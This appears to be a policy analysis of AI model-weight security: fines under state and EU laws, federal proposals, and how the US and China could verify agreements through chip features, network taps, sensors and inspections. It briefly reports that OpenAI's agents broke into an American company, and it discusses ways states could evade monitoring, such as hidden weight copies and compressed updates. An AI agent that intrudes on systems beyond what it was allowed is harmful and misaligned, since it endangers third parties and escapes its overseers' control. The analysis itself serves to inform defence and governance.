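States have so far copied one another's AI laws. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and CSIS finds much the same structure in a bill that Illinois approved in 2026, although Illinois also requires outside evaluations. A developer that complies with one of these laws has therefore done much of what the others require. The White House objects to "fifty discordant" sets of rules, and developers would have reason to worry if the states' security standards did diverge.

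A single federal standard would still be simpler, but there may not be one. The same White House document recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. If Congress followed both pieces of advice, it would remove the state rules on frontier models without giving any new regulator the job of replacing them.

The US government already has some binding powers. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Such an order restricts who may use a model but doesn't set how well the developer must protect it. The testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord are both voluntary.

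### Which fines could change a decision

A company that cares only about money complies when c ≤ L + qF, where c is the cost of complying, L is how much complying reduces its own expected losses, q is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. In the earlier example, c was $500 million, L was $200 million and q was one half, so the penalty had to be at least $600 million.

The table shows what it would take to reach that sum under each law, and includes two bills that are not in force. SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used in training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would impose fines by the day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

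| Law or bill | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 600 violations |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 201 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | Turnover of $20 billion |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | A $6 billion training run, or $2 billion for a repeat violation |
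| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | $250,000 per violation per day | One violation lasting 2,400 days, or ten lasting 240 days |

The two state fines are too small to make this company spend $500 million on security, because adding half of $1 million to $200 million makes no practical difference. The fines can still enforce cheap duties that are easy to check. If writing and publishing a framework costs $200,000, and anyone can check the company's website for it, a $1 million fine is more than enough. New York's penalty for not filing the required disclosures is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828*. A company worth billions could treat that as a fee, though it would have to explain itself to its regulator.

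The European fine could change a large developer's decision. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million. A 50 per cent chance of being caught adds $450 million to the expected loss from ignoring the rule, bringing it to $650 million, which is more than the $500 million cost of complying. A developer with $10 billion in turnover faces a fine of at most $300 million and would still save money by ignoring the rule. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. If the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine would be around $10.5 billion, enough to justify the spending even with a 3 per cent chance of being caught.

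These are maximum fines, and regulators in other industries seldom impose the maximum. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and a company could argue in court that its protection was adequate. If it had an even chance of winning, the effective value of q would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the turnover at which the fine works would double to $40 billion.

Losing the European market may be a stronger threat than any fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists restricting access among the Commission's powers. If a developer earned $30 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, a three-month ban on its models there would cost it $1.5 billion in sales. The ban would also cut off European hospitals and businesses that depend on those models, so the Commission may hesitate to impose one over a security failure that has not yet hurt anyone.

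### Proposals for a stronger federal law

The Schatz–Warner bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, where RAND's option for government standards would also put a regulator. Daily fines suit security failures better than a single fine because each day of delay adds to the total. One neglected weakness would cost a company about $91 million a year, which a leading developer could afford, but ten would cost over $900 million.

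Amodei set out a broader plan in November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, also published in November, likewise proposes examiners inside the companies.

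Such a plan would raise q in the compliance condition, because examiners who work inside a company every day are much more likely to find a weak control than officials who read its reports. It would also raise F, because a blocked training run could cost a leading developer more than any fine in the table. The examiners would need careful vetting, since they would know where the company's weaknesses are.

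The waiting period would do less for security. It would give testers two or three times as long as the voluntary 30-day review and apply to internal use, which most rules don't cover. But the weights would stay on the same servers during those months, and if the servers are at SL3, a foreign intelligence service would have another 90 days to steal a model that nobody else has. The wait would be safer if a developer first had to show that it could protect the model.

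**Regulatory capture.** Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies which ask for regulation may want it to keep smaller rivals out. Anthropic, for example, already has large security and legal teams that a newcomer would have to build. The history of the state laws suggests a different kind of capture. CSIS finds that the same few companies advised lawmakers everywhere, that the toughest bills failed, and that the ones that passed mostly copied what the companies were already doing. On this evidence, the greater danger is that large developers get rules too weak to constrain them. Better safeguards would include published reasons for each requirement, limits on regulators moving straight into jobs at the companies, and examiners who do not depend on the companies for their pay.

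One objection to security rules is that they burden small firms. The state laws largely address this with a $500 million revenue threshold, and the European Code lets small companies submit less detailed reports. But a model stolen from a small company is as dangerous as the same model stolen from a large one. Governor Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A law could base the expensive duties on what a model can do, and help small developers pay for secure computing instead of exempting them.

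One objection to waiting periods is that they could shrink American developers' lead over China. Suppose an American developer is nine months ahead and must wait 90 days with each new generation, while its Chinese rivals do not. If the wait delayed all its work, three generations would use up the lead. In practice the loss would be smaller, because staff could continue research with older models. The objection is much weaker against security rules. A rival that steals the weights can erase the nine-month lead in a day, so a developer that accepts some delay to prevent theft may keep more of its lead than one that hurries. Security rules that apply to every American developer also avoid penalising the most careful one.

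### What the laws leave out

Neither the European Code nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to withstand attacks by a state, and New York's law follows California's approach. The Code comes closest because it refers to "other expected threat actors". After the reports in December that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state hackers, a signatory could hardly claim not to expect state attacks. The AI Office could therefore press companies about such attacks under the existing rules.

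There is a reasonable case against requiring SL5 by law today. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 available only by 2028 or 2029, so every frontier developer would be in violation, and officials would soon stop enforcing the law. Lawmakers could instead require SL4 by a fixed date for models that can automate AI research, and let the regulator raise the requirement to SL5 once it exists.

Research secrets get even less attention. SB 53 refers to weights, and the Code's detailed measures protect "model parameters", which are the same thing. General precautions such as software updates and protection against phishing also help protect a training recipe, but a developer could leave the recipe in a document open to all its staff without breaking any specific rule in either text. Trade secret law lets a company sue a thief and lets prosecutors charge one, as they did in the Ding case, but it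 does not require the company to prevent the theft.

A legal duty to protect research secrets would be harder to justify than a duty to protect model weights. It would push companies to monitor staff more, restrict publishing more and question employees more closely about their families abroad. It would also need an official definition of a dangerous secret, and a broad definition could cover safety research that outsiders need to see. A narrower law could start with methods that a developer has classed as too dangerous to publish, and require the developer to protect them at least as well as it has told its board it does.

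## Enforcement between rival states

A government can enforce a security law against a domestic developer by fining it or closing its data centre. No one can do this to the United States or China, so if they agreed to guard their most powerful models, each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying.

Verifying a rival's compliance would mean looking inside laboratories that hold some of its most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls the party that must show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. The Prover has more to fear from inspections than in nuclear arms control, because an inspector who gets near a model's weights, unlike one who counts missiles, might leave with a copy.

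### How tighter security affects inspection

Suppose a developer moves its best model from ordinary servers into the isolated enclaves of the SL5 draft. An inspector's job becomes easier in several steps:

1. The developer deletes stray copies and keeps the weights in a few buildings, so inspectors have fewer places to watch.
2. Each building has a slow outgoing connection, and a meter on that line can show whether more data left than the rules allow.
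3. The machines run only signed code, which makes it easier to keep a reliable record of what they did.
4. If the model cannot run anywhere else, inspectors who watch those buildings are watching everything it does.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor a model in use. Thiergart later co-wrote the SL5 draft.

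The same changes also leave outsiders with less information. Shielded rooms give off fewer signals, and an isolated network gives foreign spies less to intercept. Employees in separate compartments know less about the whole project, so they have less to tell an interviewer. A foreign inspector is also an insider threat, a risk the developer has spent heavily to reduce.

Tighter security helps inspectors who have permission to enter and hinders everyone else. A state that fortifies its laboratories without offering any access may alarm its rival, because a building designed to stop theft looks much like one designed to hide a forbidden training run. Engineers could reduce this problem by planning for inspection before they build, for example by leaving room for meters that both states trust.

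### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They concluded that a Verifier has to establish four things:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the training and data that the Prover reported.
- Those models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
- Known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the Prover declared.
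- The Prover has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of detection. Using more methods to look for hidden data centres would raise that chance. Three independent methods that each find half of all hidden sites would together find 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But methods can fail together, as when a government frightens its engineers into silence and so defeats both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

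### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers". In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and the others would provide backup.

| Layer | What it measures | Evasion it could catch | What it could leak | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of the code and data each chip handled | A forbidden job disguised as a permitted one | Models and data, if someone breaks the chip's protection | Some versions are common, but engineers have not solved the problem of untrusted suppliers |
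| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declared job | Anything that crosses the network, unless the tap keeps it confidential | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use | Extra work on declared chips | Little from the meters; code and data from the follow-up checks | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain |
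| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Violations that need many helpers | Secrets unrelated to the violation | Nearly ready; effectiveness uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Whether accounts agree | Cover stories with gaps | Research methods that staff let slip | Precedents exist; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Hidden sites and secret plans | Potentially far more than the violation | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

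Inspectors would use the sensors mainly for what researchers call compute accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the jobs inspectors have verified account for 70 million of them, the other 2 million are equivalent to about 2,800 chips running all month. Inspectors would then use power readings to judge whether that capacity was idle.

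They also have to confirm that the declared jobs are genuine. An inspector can choose random segments of a training run, repeat them on separate computers and compare the results. If a developer falsified 2 per cent of the segments, repeating 100 of them would expose at least one fake about 87 per cent of the time. Repeating them requires the developer's code and data, so it has to happen in a small data centre that both states trust, and no such centre exists yet.

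These methods target activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, so a treaty on protecting model weights would need further checks. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps could help verify some security rules inside a data centre. Whistleblowers could reveal whether staff follow rules that plainly affect their daily work, such as a ban on personal devices.

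### Locating chips and limiting their connections

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can now train one model together. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This would catch a state that moved declared chips to a secret site, but it would also let inspectors see inside the data centres.

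A chip could instead report its own position. A trusted server sends it a question and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method reveals only a rough location, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer in its place. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on it.

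Inspectors could also limit the data that moves between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. In a hypothetical case, an outgoing line of 100 megabits per second could carry about 3 million tokens of text a second, which is plenty for answering customers. But if the group had to send 1-terabyte updates to other groups in a large training run, each update would take about 22 hours.

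This method needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The most likely way to evade it is to compress the updates. At a hundredth of the size, each update would take 13 minutes, and researchers have commercial reasons to keep improving compression.

A state could also cheat by submitting a weak model for safety testing and using a stronger one. To prevent this, both sides could run the test in a protected area of the chip, which would confirm that the weights and code match those in use without revealing them to either side. Simple versions of this are nearly ready, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Confirming the match also wouldn't make the test itself any better. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to the wording of a question can significantly alter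 a model's score.

Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they are fairly hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. A state that will not trust a sensor might accept an inspector stationed in its rival's facilities instead, but the rival would have to let the inspector in.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would attach a small guarantee processor to each AI chip and seal the two in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and report only whether they match. It could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

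It would catch a developer that declared one job and ran another, and if it worked, it would reveal almost nothing else. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Winning the trust of rival governments would be a separate task, which Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe in detail in *Part III* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

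Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design of the security hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting an existing open design, developing a new one together, or using two processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must agree. They think two processors could be affordable if the security hardware added, say, 10 per cent to the cost instead of 5. Joint design makes hidden flaws harder to insert because engineers must justify every choice to people who do not trust them.

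A sound design is useless if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would place cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If a saboteur slips n bad devices into production and inspectors sample a share p, then:

chance of sampling at least one bad device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Bad devices produced | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
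|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore good at stopping a secret training run, which needs thousands of bad devices. It is almost useless against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, as Aarne and Petrie accept. The table's figures also hold only if inspectors recognise a bad device when they examine it.

Besides reporting, the processors could block forbidden work, which would turn verification into enforcement. Whoever controlled the rules could then switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. States would also have to register or replace any powerful chips they already own that lack these devices.

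### Two states and eight secured sites

In a hypothetical agreement, States A and B would each keep the weights of their frontier models at four secured sites, with no copies elsewhere.

| Subject | What each state declares | What inspectors examine | What they monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Addresses, floor plans and outgoing connections | The building and its cables | Data leaving the site; people and equipment passing through the doors |
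| Weights | The number of copies and a fingerprint of each file | Whether each file matches its fingerprint | Records of new copies |
| Other AI chips | Numbers, serial codes and locations | A random sample of data centres | Chip movements and power use |
| Staff | How many people have access, and under what rules | Confidential interviews | A protected channel for whistleblowers |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing useful about the weights but changes completely if anyone alters one of them. A device that both states trust could do the calculation, so inspectors would never handle the file.

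Cheating would be easiest before the first inspection. An official in State A could copy a 2-terabyte model to a portable disk and put it in a safe. Inspectors could then examine all four sites perfectly for years and find nothing wrong.

State A would need relatively few chips to use the hidden copy. Suppose it owns a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. If one copy of the model needs 64 chips, the other 10,000 could run 156 copies. Training a new model in secret would be harder. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law.

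Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors or staff reports would reliably catch small-scale use, because it falls within the sensors' margin of error and involves few people. Chip features and network taps might help by keeping the weights encrypted so that only approved chips can unlock them. This would work best for a model that had always been protected this way. States A and B could therefore make a more reliable agreement about their next models than about the ones they already have.

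State A also has a selfish reason not to make a spare copy, since State B's spies or a criminal gang could steal it. A would be most tempted to make one anyway if it wanted to use the model for something it had to hide from inspectors, such as planning cyberattacks. If the agreement exempted military sites, as governments would probably demand, A could keep the copy at one of them.

### Bringing in an unwilling state

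An agreement between two states does little if a third trains a similar model without any protection. The two states could try to persuade, pay or threaten the third.

| Tool | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit how much computing a state can buy | Smuggling, retaliation and a stronger home industry |
| Conditional access | Offers customers, chips or models to states that accept checks | A state takes the benefit and later stops complying |
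| Sanctions | Cut named organisations off from trade and finance | Harm to uninvolved people; little effect on a self-sufficient state |
| Shared standards | Make joining cheaper because companies already follow the rules | Governments agree on wording and ignore the substance |
| Intelligence gathering | Looks for violations without consent | The target cannot distinguish it from theft |
| Threats of sabotage | Warn that a dangerous project will suffer damage | A mistake or a reprisal leads to war |

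Export controls already affect who can train large models. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must join an agreement. If the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong weight security, it might not need foreign agreement, at least for a while. Keeping that lead would require much better security than its leading companies have today.

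China can retaliate because it supplies the rare earth metals that many electronics makers need. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American limits on AI chips have since strained the truce. Chips are therefore part of a wider trade bargain, so Washington cannot easily reserve them as a reward for good behaviour on AI.

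Looser limits on chip sales could still be a useful reward for accepting monitoring. Baker and colleagues observe that blanket bans also block harmless uses, and that governments could relax them if they could verify how buyers use the chips. A country that accepted monitoring would get more computing power, and the seller would earn more.

Access to finished models is a less convincing offer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. A government that gave up its own frontier project in return for access to American models would have to consider that the United States might cut it off in a later dispute.

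Sanctions are suited to punishing a particular theft, as when the United States penalised five Chinese entities tied to Linwei Ding. They are less likely to change a government's mind about a technology it considers vital. Shared standards help a state that is willing to join but does not know what its developers should do, though they put no pressure on anyone.

Intelligence gathering is the only form of verification that already works without the other side's permission. The evidence is hard to use, because a state may have to publish it to convince a third country, and publishing it may expose the source. Spying on laboratories also gives the target a good reason to tighten security further, which makes later violations harder to detect.

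Threats of sabotage are the most dangerous tool. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states expect rivals to disable any project that seeks to dominate them. Supporters can argue that the threat requires no treaty or inspectors, but a state that acts on weak evidence may attack an ordinary data centre, and the victim may answer with missiles. The threat also discourages states from honestly declaring their secured sites, because rivals could use the list to choose targets.

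### What the governments have said

In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China confirmed that the two governments would hold talks. The talks would end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina.

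Bessent's aim suits rival states unusually well because each government can keep criminals away from its own developers' weights without admitting foreign inspectors, and each gains if the other does the same. The aim fits poorly with open-weight releases, which let anyone download the model.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted the talks to be technical, not political. The first session took place in September within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can offer concessions on chips and tariffs in exchange for commitments, which may help, but a trade dispute, over soya beans for example, could also interrupt talks about AI escaping human control.

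Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly identical promises about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions side by side. Neither version includes inspections, a limit on training or a security standard for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough at the summit, though some experts valued working groups that could stop problems from escalating.

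Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Three days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

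Bessent was more specific on 11 November, when he said he hoped for a shared channel for risk warnings and an exchange of standards for testing large models (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026)). Six days later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

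Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They did not resolve their dispute over AI chips, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether an officer weighed the decision or merely pressed a button.

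The European Union's AI Act covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, so the EU can make access to its market depend on security without negotiating a treaty. The EU has much less influence over a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use, and the Act exempts military systems.

### Promises by Chinese developers

Some Chinese companies have made safety commitments. In 2024, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) signed the Seoul commitments, which include protecting unreleased weights. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a concrete safeguard whether or not the American accusations about distillation are true.

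Outsiders cannot check most of these promises, a weakness they share with the American ones. A company that publishes its weights has much less reason to guard them after release, but it still has to protect the model before then, along with its training methods and any stronger model it keeps for itself. Developers in the two countries therefore have more in common on security than one would expect from their release policies.

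### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

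The signatories worried that competition would intensify as AI sped up AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later, a smaller request than an immediate pause. According to Fortune, the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

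OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement. Sam Altman had said after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories know their companies' work better than outsiders do, but some of them would gain if rivals had to slow down too. Neither fact shows whether the tools can work. The request still fits the technical evidence, because someone has to build and test the tools years before a treaty could depend on them.

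The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without early groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or coordinate by much worse means. This is persuasive because if engineers started today and needed two years to develop a hardware guarantee, they would finish in late 2028, months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028.

### Whether agreement is realistic

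Sceptics doubt that the United States and China will ever accept serious limits on a technology that both consider decisive for their economies and armed forces. If one state complied while the other cheated successfully, the cheater might gain a lasting advantage. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, while AI inspectors would start with mostly unfinished tools and have to check chips and software that change every year. The statements of 2026 support this view, since after three summits the two governments had agreed on little more than to talk and to warn each other.

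The proposals also differ in which models they would cover. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for international oversight ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a factor of 10,000. The lowest would cover models smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Above a set threshold, the treaty they propose would require audits of models, information security and company governance, and would allow a network of national safety institutes to order a pause. The American and Chinese governments have shown no sign of giving foreign officials that power.

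Baker and colleagues reply that a severe scare can change what governments accept. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick cooperation, the first between bitter rivals. Governments can have the tools ready in case of such a scare, though they cannot count on one coming at the right time.

Smaller steps can also be worthwhile without a treaty. Better weight security is the clearest example, because it benefits the state that pays for it even if its rival does nothing. A state that limits training unilaterally may fall behind, but securing its weights makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them. Both governments could therefore bring their developers up to SL4 out of self-interest, which would also help keep a dangerous model away from criminals and terrorists in the other country.

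An incident channel costs little and could prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company in July. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning with technical details they could check would have given them a reason to wait before responding. Because a hostile state could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, the technical details would matter more than an apology.

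When concessions would expose a state to cheating by its rival, the two states can make them in small, reciprocal steps. If a full set of concessions would cost a state $100 billion if its rival cheated, the state could divide them into ten equal parts and make each one only after the rival had matched the last. It would then risk about $10 billion at a time. This does not always work, because a state cannot take back a training method it has revealed, and a rival may cooperate for nine rounds in order to cheat in the tenth.

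The two governments could begin with old models that are no longer worth stealing. Each would put one in a secured site, let the other's inspectors install meters and network taps, and then try to smuggle the weights out or run an undeclared job undetected. Neither side would lose a useful secret if the safeguards failed, and engineers would learn which of the six layers work against an opponent with a state's resources.
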